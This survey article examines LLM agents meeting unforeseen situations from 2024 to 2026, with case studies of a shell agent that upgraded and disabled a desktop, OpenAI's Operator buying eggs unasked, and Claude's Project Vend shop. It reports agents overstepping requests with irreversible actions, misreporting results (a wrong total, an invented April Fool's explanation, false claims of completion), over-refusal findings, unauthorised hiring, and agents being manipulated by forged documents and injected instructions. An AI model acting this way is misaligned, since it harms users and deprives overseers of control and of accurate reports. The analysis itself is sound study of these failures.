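# Deployed language-model agents in unexpected real-world situations, 2024 to 2026

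## Agents, unexpected situations, and two ways to fail

An agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions such as sending an email, running a command or placing an order. The model alone is a program that continues text, and most people first used it as a chatbot. An agent can go from one step to the next without a person in between. Since 2024, companies, hobbyists and researchers have set agents to run small shops, look after databases, write to strangers and manage staff. An agent's operator is whoever sets it running and gives it its instructions.

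Most episodes that draw attention involve an agent doing something its operator had not foreseen. The remedy depends on whether the agent lacked something it needed or had everything it needed and chose badly. An operator can supply a missing fact, but an agent that chose badly with the facts in view may well do so again, however much information it is given. Telling the two failures apart takes some knowledge of how an agent works.

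### How an agent works

The model reads a text that contains its task, writes a request to use a tool, and stops. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and returns it all to the model, which writes its next request. The loop ends when the model writes an answer with no tool request or reaches a limit set by the operator. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes agents, in which the model picks the next step, from "workflows", in which programmers fix the order of the steps beforehand. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, classed nine of them without reservation as agents in this sense. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended jobs in which nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns that their errors can compound.

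 In those nine, the model alone decides which tool to use next.

The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools, memory and checks around the model, and the software that runs the loop. (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reserves the word "harness" for the software that runs the loop; "scaffold" covers both here.) The model keeps nothing from one round of the loop to the next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes it as a stateless engine and treats an agent's behaviour as the joint product of model and scaffold. If an agent seems to remember something, the scaffold has put it back into the model's input. So when an agent "forgets" an instruction, the cause may be software that the model's maker didn't write.

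That text usually begins with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions on the agent's role and rules. Descriptions of the tools follow, then the request, then a growing record of what the agent has done and what came back. All of it has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026), a worked guide for programmers, gives 1 million tokens for two Claude models of that spring and 200,000 for earlier ones. The agent in the guide, which had to compare eight review articles on ageing research, started with about 1,000 tokens, reached 166,000 after four articles and finished at 335,000. Long texts cause trouble well before the limit. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall information less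 accurately as the window fills.

Agents that work for hours therefore need a way to remove old text. The usual method is compaction, in which the model summarizes the work so far and the scaffold discards the rest. An agent can also keep notes in a file and reread them later. In a second run of the same task, a 2,783-token summary replaced the earlier record. When He checked the summary for six details, three central facts had survived, but three figures from appendix tables had not.

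An agent that loses a table cell can open the article again, but a lost rule is harder to recover. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of the statements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without the prohibitions. Language models classified the constraints, and a second model put the overall loss at 24.5% where the first had put it at 19%, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

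Summaries can also add things. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reply to a friend with film titles, "as per their request". The summary gave the next step as sending the list of films, without marking this as a guess, and the agent sent every title it had found, including those the friend had not asked for. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a related effect, in which agents working from a summary more often kept acting when they should have stopped.

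Permissions are the accounts, passwords and access rights that an agent's tools carry, and they limit how much damage an error can do. An agent that can read a database but not change it cannot delete it. A scaffold can also include approval checkpoints, where a person must agree before the agent continues. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment with an AI shopkeeper, the agent had no access to a payment interface, so every purchase went through a human. A system prompt instruction such as "ask before buying" offers much weaker protection, because it works only if the model follows it.

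### What instructions leave open

An unexpected situation is one that the agent's instructions do not clearly settle. Suppose a family has an agent handle the bookings for a holiday cottage, with instructions on prices, cleaning days and refunds. Late one evening a guest writes that the previous visitors have left a cat behind. The instructions do not mention animals. The agent could write to the previous visitors, ring an animal shelter, offer the guest a refund or wake the owner. A human caretaker would probably deal with it in one phone call.

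A new rule about animals won't help the owner when a pipe bursts next month. Rules can also conflict. "Never disturb us after ten" and "report damage at once" are both sensible, but no one can follow both when the pipe bursts at midnight. A longer list takes up more room in the context window and makes the prompt harder to maintain. Anthropic advises against a "laundry list of edge cases" and recommends a small set of varied, typical examples.

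Many gaps in the instructions also come to light only once the work has begun. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted such gaps in database and programming tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a test from the company Scale AI. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is; others had ambiguous wording or two requirements that contradicted each other. Claude Opus 4.6's questions uncovered 61% of the planted gaps when the model could explore the databases, and 11% when it had only the written task. An operator drafting instructions is in much the same position as the model with only the written task, so some decisions will always fall to the agent, including whether to stop and ask.

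### Capability gaps, judgment failures and setup failures

A capability gap is a failure that occurs because the agent lacked a fact, memory, tool or skill it needed. A judgment failure occurs when the agent had the relevant facts and skills but decided badly, for example by acting when it should have asked. A setup failure is a weakness in permissions, backups or supervision that let an agent's error do harm. The people who arranged the deployment are responsible for setup failures.

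For any given case, three questions help to sort them:

1. Was the relevant fact in the agent's context when it acted?
2. Had the agent the skill to use that fact?
3. Did it act against the fact all the same?

A case involves a capability gap if the agent lacked a fact or skill it needed, and a judgment failure if it had both but acted against the fact anyway. Laboratory studies show that either can occur without the other, and also show where the two are hard to tell apart.

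*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how agents behave when a rule drops out of their context. Each of seven models received a rule, such as a ban on email to addresses outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in context, but after a single compaction, which replaced the earlier context with a summary, they broke it in 30% of runs. For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also compared two versions of the same summary. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when it was restored. The agent in the first case no longer had the rule, though someone who saw only the forbidden email would call it disobedience. The 30% figure is not an estimate for everyday products, because the experiment forced the summaries to be very short. Violations fell to 7% when a summary could run to 300 words, and compaction did not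 increase them when the rule was in a system message that the scaffold preserved.

On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information. When it had to notice what was missing and ask a simulated colleague, it solved 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. Both models clearly had the skill to write the queries and could have asked for the missing facts. Trinh and colleagues call the difference a judgment gap. Noticing one's own ignorance is arguably a skill too, and their finding that further training made a smaller model better at asking gives that view some support. In real cases, a workable rule is to count going ahead as a judgment failure if the agent had signs of the gap in its context and a way to ask, and as a capability gap if nothing hinted that information was missing.

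More capable agents are not reliably better at doing only what the user asked. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks in which the environment contained both a useful hint and an instruction unrelated to the task. GPT-5.5 had the highest capability score but a comparatively low score for keeping to the user's task, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored nearly as well on the second measure as on the first. The most common failure was over-compliance, with many agents following the unrelated instruction while they kept working on the user's task.

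Acting against a known fact is the hardest of the three to establish. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models a choice between an option that met a business goal but harmed people and a harmless option that served the goal less well. When asked directly, the models rated harm much as people do, but GPT-4o chose the harmless option in only 44% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it in 96%, but when the only damage was to inexpensive, replaceable objects, it chose the option that met the goal just 13% of the time. A model can therefore weigh harm badly by being too cautious as well as by being reckless. Because these are older models forced to choose between two options, the results are better evidence that recognising harm is separate from giving it due weight than evidence of how any agent now in use behaves.

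Failures in longer tasks are harder to classify. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audited 100 failed runs. In 21% of them, the agent ran a check that showed the violation but left the fault in place through four submissions. The agent had this information in its context, but it may not have been able to fix the fault, so these runs don't prove bad judgment. Another 24% ended in collapse, often a loop of identical tool calls, which looks like a lack of ability.

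A single deletion can fall under any of these headings. Suppose a village choir asks an agent to free space on its shared drive, and the agent deletes a folder called "Old recordings", which held the only copies of forty years of concerts. This is a capability gap if the treasurer had written "leave the recordings alone" at the start and a compaction removed that sentence from the agent's context. It is a judgment failure if the sentence was still in the context and the agent, having searched the drive and found no other copies, deleted the folder anyway because that was the quickest way to reach the target. Both cases also involve a setup failure, because the choir had given the agent the right to delete files permanently and had kept no backup.

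More than one heading can apply to the same case. For example, compaction might remove the treasurer's sentence, while the agent can still see that the files date from the 1980s and that there is no second copy. If it then deletes the folder's contents without asking, from a drive with no backup, the loss has no single cause. The folder is empty in every version of the case, so only a record of what was in the agent's context can show which version occurred.

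### Where the cases come from

Evidence about agents comes from three kinds of setting. In ordinary use, an operator wants a job done and nobody has planned to study the result. In a field experiment, researchers set up a real deployment, with real customers, money or mail, to watch what the agent does. In a laboratory test, the situation is artificial, and often so are the choices available to the agent.

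*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work at two points on this range. Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional company, gave them control of email and then set their goals in conflict. Shapira and colleagues had twenty AI researchers interact with agents for two weeks, some in good faith and some trying to cause trouble. Those agents disclosed confidential information to strangers and damaged an email system while trying, unsuccessfully, to delete a secret. In several cases they reported a task as complete when it was not. The two-week trial is closer to a field experiment, although people who try to provoke failures will see more of them than an ordinary operator would.

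Real deployments cannot show how often agents fail, because each unexpected situation usually occurs only once and leaves an incomplete record. In a laboratory, experimenters can repeat a situation hundreds of times, and they know whether the agent had the rule in view because they control what it sees. The cases that follow come from ordinary use and field experiments, where agents met unplanned situations while doing real jobs. In 2026, agents under security evaluation also reached real systems outside their tests, but their operators had set them to find and exploit weaknesses, so those events mainly concern how well a test contains an agent built to attack.

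## Small errands carried too far, 2024 and 2025

In two of the earliest well-documented cases from ordinary use, agents went beyond a request to find something. In September 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent to find and connect to a desktop computer on his home network. The agent kept going after it had connected, and left the desktop unable to start. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked another agent to find cheap eggs. It ordered a dozen without his asking, and he paid $31.43 for them.

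### A desktop that would not start

Shlegeris used a simple scaffold that let Claude run commands from his laptop and see the results. In a post that Neowin quotes, he explained that he didn't know his desktop's network address, so he asked the agent to connect to whichever machine on the network would accept SSH, the usual way of logging in to one computer from another. Then he walked away and forgot about it. According to the extract in Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, he later told The Register that he had expected the agent to find the computer and stop.

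Shlegeris also published the session under his username, and *agent_log.txt* (bshlgrs, 2024) gives the commands with their output. The agent first logged in to the wrong machine, a remote one named in its prompt, and he corrected it. It then worked alone for about ten minutes.

| Time, 29 September 2024 | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 18:50 | Started scanning the network. Several scans ran into the scaffold's 15-second limit, so it tried other methods. |
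| 18:52 | Found the desktop, logged in and checked its name. |
| 18:53 | Looked at disk space, memory, running programs and logs. Listed the available updates and began upgrading 268 packages. |
| 18:54 | Started a second upgrade in the background, although the first was still running. |
| 18:55 to 18:59 | Checked progress repeatedly and wrote a script to monitor it. |
| 18:59 | Offered a restart command as advice for later, then lost its connection to the desktop. |
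| From 19:01 | Logged in again, changed the boot menu and restarted the desktop, which did not come back. |

A careful assistant would have stopped at 18:52 and reported the address. Checking the machine's name was part of the job, because the system prompt included an instruction to test whether the agent had succeeded. Checking the disk space was unnecessary but harmless. The upgrade was a new job that nobody had requested, and the agent began it about a minute after logging in. It had just written that the upgrade could take a while and might require a restart. It had also found that nobody was logged in and concluded that it was safe to proceed. The line of output that showed this also showed that the desktop had been on for only 11 minutes, which suggested that someone might be about to use it.

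The agent's instructions were to include a command in almost every message and to continue without help wherever possible. The first rule made it hard to finish, because the loop ends only when the agent sends a message without a tool request. The prompt also included the line "you don't need to ask before installing software". That permission most naturally covers tools that a task needs, and the agent had read it that way minutes earlier, when it planned to install a network scanner if the laptop lacked one. Upgrading 268 packages didn't help with any part of the request. The prompt also made an exception for steps that risked causing inconvenience, which could reasonably include a restart.

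It is less clear that the agent chose the first restart. At 18:59 it wrote that the upgrade was nearly complete and should finish undisturbed. It then gave the user a restart command, with the warning to "only run this command after you're certain the upgrade has completed", but put the command inside the same tags it used for its own commands. The connection dropped, and at 19:01 the desktop showed an uptime of one minute. The scaffold had most likely run the command immediately. At least twice before, the agent had signed off with a command for the user to try later, and both times the scaffold ran it and returned the output. After one of these, the agent replied "Thank you for the update", as though a person had typed the output. So the agent was already trying to hand the job back by 18:55, but the scaffold kept running its commands and prompting it to continue.

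The agent clearly chose the second restart. After the first, the desktop was running on its old kernel (the core of the operating system), and anyone on the network with the right key could still log in, so the original request remained satisfied. The agent noticed that the boot menu lacked the new kernel, ran a command to add it, and got back a list of what the machine could start from. The two older kernels on the list each had an initrd, a small temporary file system that a kernel usually needs to start, but the new kernel had none. The agent called the update a success and restarted the machine.

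The missing initrd probably caused the failure, since the first restart seems to have interrupted the upgrade before it finished setting up the new kernel. This is an inference, because the log does not include what appeared on the desktop's own screen. The older kernels were still on the disk, and someone sitting at the machine could probably have started it from one of them. Shlegeris, who was by then back at his laptop, saw that the agent had edited the boot menu and, in his words, "was amused enough to just let it continue".

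The decision to upgrade counts as a judgment failure under the three questions. The agent had the request in its context and had written down the main risk. It could have told Shlegeris that it had connected and stopped there. It lacked one relevant fact, which was why he wanted the connection. Someone who asks for a login usually wants to do something with it, so guessing at a further task was not absurd, but the agent could have asked what the task was.

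The second restart is closer to a capability gap. The only evidence of trouble in the agent's context was something missing from a list of file names, and the agent may not have been able to tell what the omission meant. To help settle this, one could give the same model the list and ask whether the new kernel would start.

The setup was also flawed. Slashdot notes that the agent could log in without a password and had full administrator rights on the desktop. The scaffold ran every command without approval, including those the agent had meant as advice.

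### Eggs that nobody had ordered

Operator was OpenAI's first agent for carrying out tasks on the web. At launch, it was available only to $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro subscribers, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*. It read web pages from screenshots and acted on them with a mouse and keyboard, so it could use an ordinary shop's website without a special connection to the shop.

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Fowler describes asking Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and giving it his address. He also logged it in to his grocery delivery services, which let it use the credit cards he had saved there. He writes that he didn't think about this at the time.

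Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, another service. He left his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had spent $31.43: $13.19 for the eggs, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, $3 for priority, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. It reported the purchase afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68.

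OpenAI required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, such as making a purchase or sending an email. When Fowler contacted the company, it replied that Operator had made a mistake and had fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun work on stricter confirmation requirements and on better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

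The request was somewhat ambiguous. A $5.99 carton was not for sale on its own, and meeting the minimum with eggs alone would have taken four cartons, or $23.96 before delivery, so "cheapest" could mean the lowest price per carton or the lowest bill. To compare bills, an agent has to fill a basket and go to the checkout, where the delivery charges appear, and it is then very close to placing an order. An assistant given an address and the logins might even have thought Fowler wanted to buy the eggs. The confirmation rule exists for this kind of doubt. On either reading of the request, Operator should have stopped at the checkout and shown him the price.

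The three questions are harder to answer here because no log was published. The request was in Operator's context and used the word "find". Operator could have paused for Fowler's input before buying, as it had elsewhere, so the most likely explanation is a failure of judgment. But it may have misread the checkout page and pressed the final button to see the full price, in which case the purchase came from a capability gap. The wrong total in its report slightly supports this, though Fowler thinks Instacart's page had obscured some of the fees. It is also unclear where the confirmation rule was. OpenAI could have put it in the system prompt, trained the model to follow it, or built it into separate software, so Operator may not have had the rule in its context.

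Fowler's claim that Operator "actively broke out of safety guardrails" is stronger than his evidence. OpenAI admitted that confirmations were occasionally missing, which suggests that Operator was expected to ask for confirmation on its own and sometimes failed to. If so, there may have been no barrier at the checkout to break through, which would be a failure in OpenAI's setup. The saved credit cards were another weakness, which Fowler had introduced without noticing.

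The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the purchase to 7 February 2025 and lists only one report of it. The NZ Herald ran the same column, so its version is not independent confirmation. The purchase is still in little doubt, because Fowler received the eggs and OpenAI accepted that Operator was at fault.

### Whether a better model would have stopped

Both agents ran on models that are now old, and some of their mistakes look like the result of limited ability. While looking for a cheaper internet plan for Fowler, Operator missed a minus sign and mistook a saving of $13 a month for a price of $13 a month. It also put the wrong date on a calendar. Shlegeris's agent declared the upgrade complete after a restart had apparently interrupted it. Similar errors could explain the wrong total on the eggs and the restart that disabled the desktop.

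They do much less to explain why the agents kept going, since reporting a result and waiting is easier than other things the agents did. Shlegeris's agent got past several failed scans to find the right machine, and it warned that interrupting an upgrade could leave the system in an inconsistent state. Operator noticed a minimum order and turned down an offer of Instacart membership. When Fowler asked it for the full cost of the internet plan, it found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

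Recognising where a request ends may be a separate skill, and these models may have had little of it. If so, models will not necessarily gain it as they become more capable. *No More, No Less* suggests as much, because it found only a weak link between capability and keeping to the task. Its test used planted distractions, whereas Shlegeris's agent found its extra job by looking around, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a stronger model in the same scaffold would have stopped at 18:52.

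An agent that checks every step saves its user very little work, and Fowler counted Operator's constant pauses for information among its biggest limitations. Purchases are easy to single out for confirmation because they are rare, cost money and happen at a recognisable point on the page. OpenAI promised better detection of ambiguity, which would still leave the model to decide whether to ask, and a stricter confirmation requirement. The requirement could mean a software block that only the user can lift, but OpenAI did not specify this in its statement or give a figure for how often Operator had skipped the question. The promise therefore does not show that later versions asked more reliably.

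OpenAI later offered Instant Checkout, a service for buying things inside ChatGPT, but retreated from it about five months after announcing it. The Information reported the retreat as a sign of chaotic product planning, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI was trying to solve the problem Fowler had met. A firmer safeguard is to leave payment to a person, as Anthropic did in *Project Vend*. Under that arrangement, Fowler would have needed one click to buy the eggs himself.

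## Claude as an office shopkeeper, 2025

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and the shop lost money. A second phase, with newer models and better tools, was making a profit every week by the autumn.

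The idea came from a simulated vending business that Andon Labs had built to test language models. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, the company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, say they thought a real machine would be fun and perhaps scientifically useful. They expected people to vandalise one in a public place, so they pitched the idea to Anthropic, which was already a customer. Most of what is known about the project comes from these two companies. Both have an interest in how the project is perceived, though they have published plenty of unflattering material about the agent.

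### The shop and its customers

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic nicknamed the shopkeeper Claudius, and in the first phase it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the part of the system prompt that Anthropic published, the agent owned a vending machine, had to "generate profits", and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also included rough limits on order sizes and a note that people at Andon Labs would restock and inspect the machine for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. Anthropic told the agent that it could sell more unusual things than snacks. The published excerpt has no rules about discounts, refunds, theft or hiring, so the agent had to decide how to handle these based on its goal of making a profit.

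Claudius could search the web, change the prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It kept notes on things such as its cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking for physical help, but the tool sent no real email. Andon Labs played the wholesalers without making this apparent to Claudius, though a bad order could still lose the shop money.

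The customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Few ordinary workplaces would have so many customers who knew how language models fail and enjoyed making them fail. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of several AI and related companies, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes several attempts to trick the agents on most days at every site. The report doesn't identify the office in each example, so some examples may not be from Project Vend.

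### A month of bad bargains

Claudius did parts of the job well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. When an employee suggested taking pre-orders for special items, it used Slack to announce a "Custom Concierge" service. It refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. Another employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others wanted one too, and Claudius began selling what it called "specialty metal items".

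Claudius quoted prices for the tungsten cubes without research and sold them for less than they had cost. One large purchase of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Staff also talked it into issuing discount codes, and it let other customers use those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave away a few items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. Another customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up.

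The invented account looks like a capability gap. Claudius either lacked the right details or failed to retrieve them, and language models often make up plausible details in such cases. The Coke Zero case is closer to a judgment failure, because a customer had told Claudius the relevant fact. The cubes are harder to classify. Claudius could have searched for prices and didn't, but it may not have seen its own costs, since Anthropic later changed the inventory system to always show them.

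An employee asked Claudius why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up "99%" of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and drop discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. The plan may have dropped out of its context without Claudius rereading it or keeping a note, in which case the next request for a discount would have looked like a new question. Or Claudius may still have had the plan in context and given in anyway, despite having drawn the right conclusion. Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase, so the first explanation is quite possible, but it is not established.

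### The agent that said it wore a blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius responded irritably and threatened to find other "options for restocking services". That night it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*. It then began writing as though it were human.

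The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius responded with alarm and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Eventually it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting with security in which someone told it that it had been modified to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to the puzzled staff and went back to running the shop.

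The agent had invented both the joke it blamed for its behavior and the meeting it cited as evidence. Its explanation was a self-report, an agent's own later account of why it acted as it did. Anyone relying on the notes alone would have found a sensible but false explanation for the whole episode.

Anthropic says it does not know what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. It notes that the setup was somewhat deceptive and that Claudius had discovered part of the deception, for example that it was using Slack when it had been told it was using email. It also treats the episode as an example of how unpredictable models can be in very long contexts. Anthropic was also worried by how quickly Claudius became suspicious of Andon Labs, since an agent that became suspicious of a legitimate supplier in this way could do real damage.

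The distinction between missing facts and bad judgment doesn't help much here. The published prompt described Claudius as "a digital agent", so it presumably had that fact available throughout. Nothing suggests that Claudius considered the fact and decided to ignore it, so a lapse in ability of unknown cause is a better description than a bad decision. The prompt also gave it a name, a home office and a business of its own, and weeks of conversation in that role may have influenced it more than that one phrase, though this is speculation.

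### A second phase with a manager

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also kept making many other changes, so there was no clear boundary between the phases. Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation. The business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", gained a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

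| Change in phase two | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Customer records | Keeping track of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders |
| Inventory that always showed the purchase cost | Avoiding sales at a loss |
| A web browser and deeper search | Comparing suppliers and checking prices and delivery times |
| Payment links | Collecting money before ordering an item |
| Reminders and feedback forms | Following up on tasks and asking customers for their views |
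| Required checks on new requests | Researching the price and the delivery time before quoting them |
| A second agent, "Seymour Cash", as CEO | Setting targets and approving financial decisions |
| A third agent, "Clothius" | Designing and ordering custom merchandise |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of the weekly results, which shows heavy losses in April and May and a profit in every week from October. Branded stress balls earned a margin of more than 40%, while branded hats sold at a 50% loss. Some of the tungsten cubes also became profitable, which was much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser machine and could engrave logos itself. At least part of the improvement therefore came from equipment that people bought. People also still stocked the shelves and had to rescue the agents from awkward situations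 with customers.

Anthropic counts the required checks among its most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, Anthropic prompted it to check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both were more realistic. One likely reason the checks helped is that customers press hardest when the agent names a price, and searching beforehand gives it a supplier's figure to counter that pressure. Anthropic compares procedures to institutional memory. A checklist can help an agent avoid repeating a loss it no longer remembers.

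The CEO, Cash, was less successful. It could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. In one message Cash required its own approval for every financial decision and ruled out margins below 50%. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all of the revenue where a discount would have given up only part. Without the sums involved, it is impossible to tell whether the shop became less generous or was generous in a different way.

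Anthropic concludes that the business may have made money despite its CEO, Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so a second opinion from Cash was likely to contain the same mistakes. Cash also got a figure wrong in its message about margins. It said sales were $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, but sales of $2,649.20 left a gap of $12,350.80.

Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Firmer prompts eventually stopped most of these chats. Andon Labs reports the same kind of escalation from a CEO agent that was waiting for staff to handle some refunds. After about half an hour without an answer, it was writing in capitals about a nuclear payment apocalypse and creating dozens of useless notes and tasks. In Project Vend, Clothius worked better than Cash. Anthropic thinks this was partly because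 Clothius had a separate job, which left Claudius free to sell food and drink.

### Onions, thieves and a vote

Three incidents from the second phase involved situations nobody had written instructions for. In the first, a product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree to a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Cash was enthusiastic, found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65, worth $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January and the two sides would settle the difference in cash, so the shop would never handle the onions and would only be betting on their price. The shop would owe the engineer $60 if onions rose to $0.80, and the engineer would owe the shop $60 if they fell to $0.50.

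Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958 which, according to Anthropic, bans contracts of exactly this kind. Cash apologised for "the initial overreach" and cancelled the plan. The agents had lacked an obscure fact and acted on it as soon as they had it, which makes this a fairly clear capability gap, although the model may well have come across the law in training and failed to connect it with the request. In the first phase, by contrast, an employee explained the problem with the discounts and Claudius agreed, but the change lasted only days. Even without the law, the onion contract was a poor idea for a shop meant to make a profit, since it offered no margin and carried open-ended risk.

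In the shoplifting case, an employee claimed to have seen several people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it did not know who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating a wage of $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down and added that the plan "would need CEO approval anyway".

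Claudius could have compared the stock with its sales records to see whether anything was missing, or asked Andon Labs for a camera, as a human shopkeeper might have. The wage suggests that it did not know the legal minimum or did not think to check. Its last remark matters more because it suggests that Claudius knew it needed permission and had begun hiring without it, which would be a failure of judgment. But Claudius made the remark after the objection, and may have thought of the rule only then, while looking for a way out of an embarrassing conversation. Hiring may also have seemed less strange to Claudius than it does to a reader, since its original prompt had invited it to pay people by the hour for physical work.

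The election was meant only to choose a name for the new CEO agent. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted the claim without evidence. The same colleague then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius lost track of the vote's purpose and announced that Mihir had become the actual CEO of the business. The people running the project had to take back control and give it to Cash, the agent they had already chosen as CEO.

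Claudius showed poor judgment in accepting a block of votes on one person's word, because it could have asked the absent voters to confirm their votes on Slack. Its confusion of the name of a position with the person who holds it looks more like a failure to follow the conversation. The overseers should also have prevented a Slack vote from changing who was in charge.

Sometimes an agent cannot check who is giving it orders. At one of Andon Labs' machines, the scaffold showed the agent only the display names of Slack users. Some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Better judgment would have helped the agent question the price, but it could hardly have detected the impersonation. No order went out because a person still had to approve the final purchase.

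### Three weeks in a newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees were losing interest in tricking Claudius, so the company lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters tested the setups from both phases. According to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), the newspaper's technology columnist, Joanna Stern, led the trial. Two other outlets retold the results in some detail.

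Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that Claudius started with $1,000. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time on its own. Early on, it told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then about 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", in which everything in the machine would be free for two hours. Another member of staff convinced it that charging for goods at all was against the paper's policy, and the prices stayed at zero. Claudius later ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation it had refused to buy.

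Cash ended the free offer. Long responded with forged documents in which a board suspended Cash's powers and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. Wilkins writes that Cash resisted a little before giving in, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* says both agents accepted the documents without question. Everything became free again, and the trial ended after three weeks. The Decoder reports losses of more than $1,000, roughly the starting balance, while Wilkins writes that Claudius was about $1,000 in debt, which would mean it lost nearly twice as much.

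Claudius at first refused to buy the PlayStation, which shows that it could recognise a bad purchase and turn it down. It was later persuaded to buy the console and, The Decoder reports, justified it as a marketing expense. The forged board papers were harder to handle, because an agent that reads documents in a chat may have little evidence of whether they are genuine. Even so, the papers gave the customer who produced them what she wanted, and a cautious manager would have checked with the people who ran the project. Their own controls had also weakened by then. A PlayStation 5 costs far more than the $80 limit, so either a person approved the order or the limit did not work as intended.

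The newsroom shop failed completely as a business, and its customers needed only persuasion and some forged documents to make that happen. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its models, still described the trial as "enormous progress". This may be fair compared with the first phase, when the agent needed much less persuading to give things away.

### Missing tools, eagerness to please and tired customers

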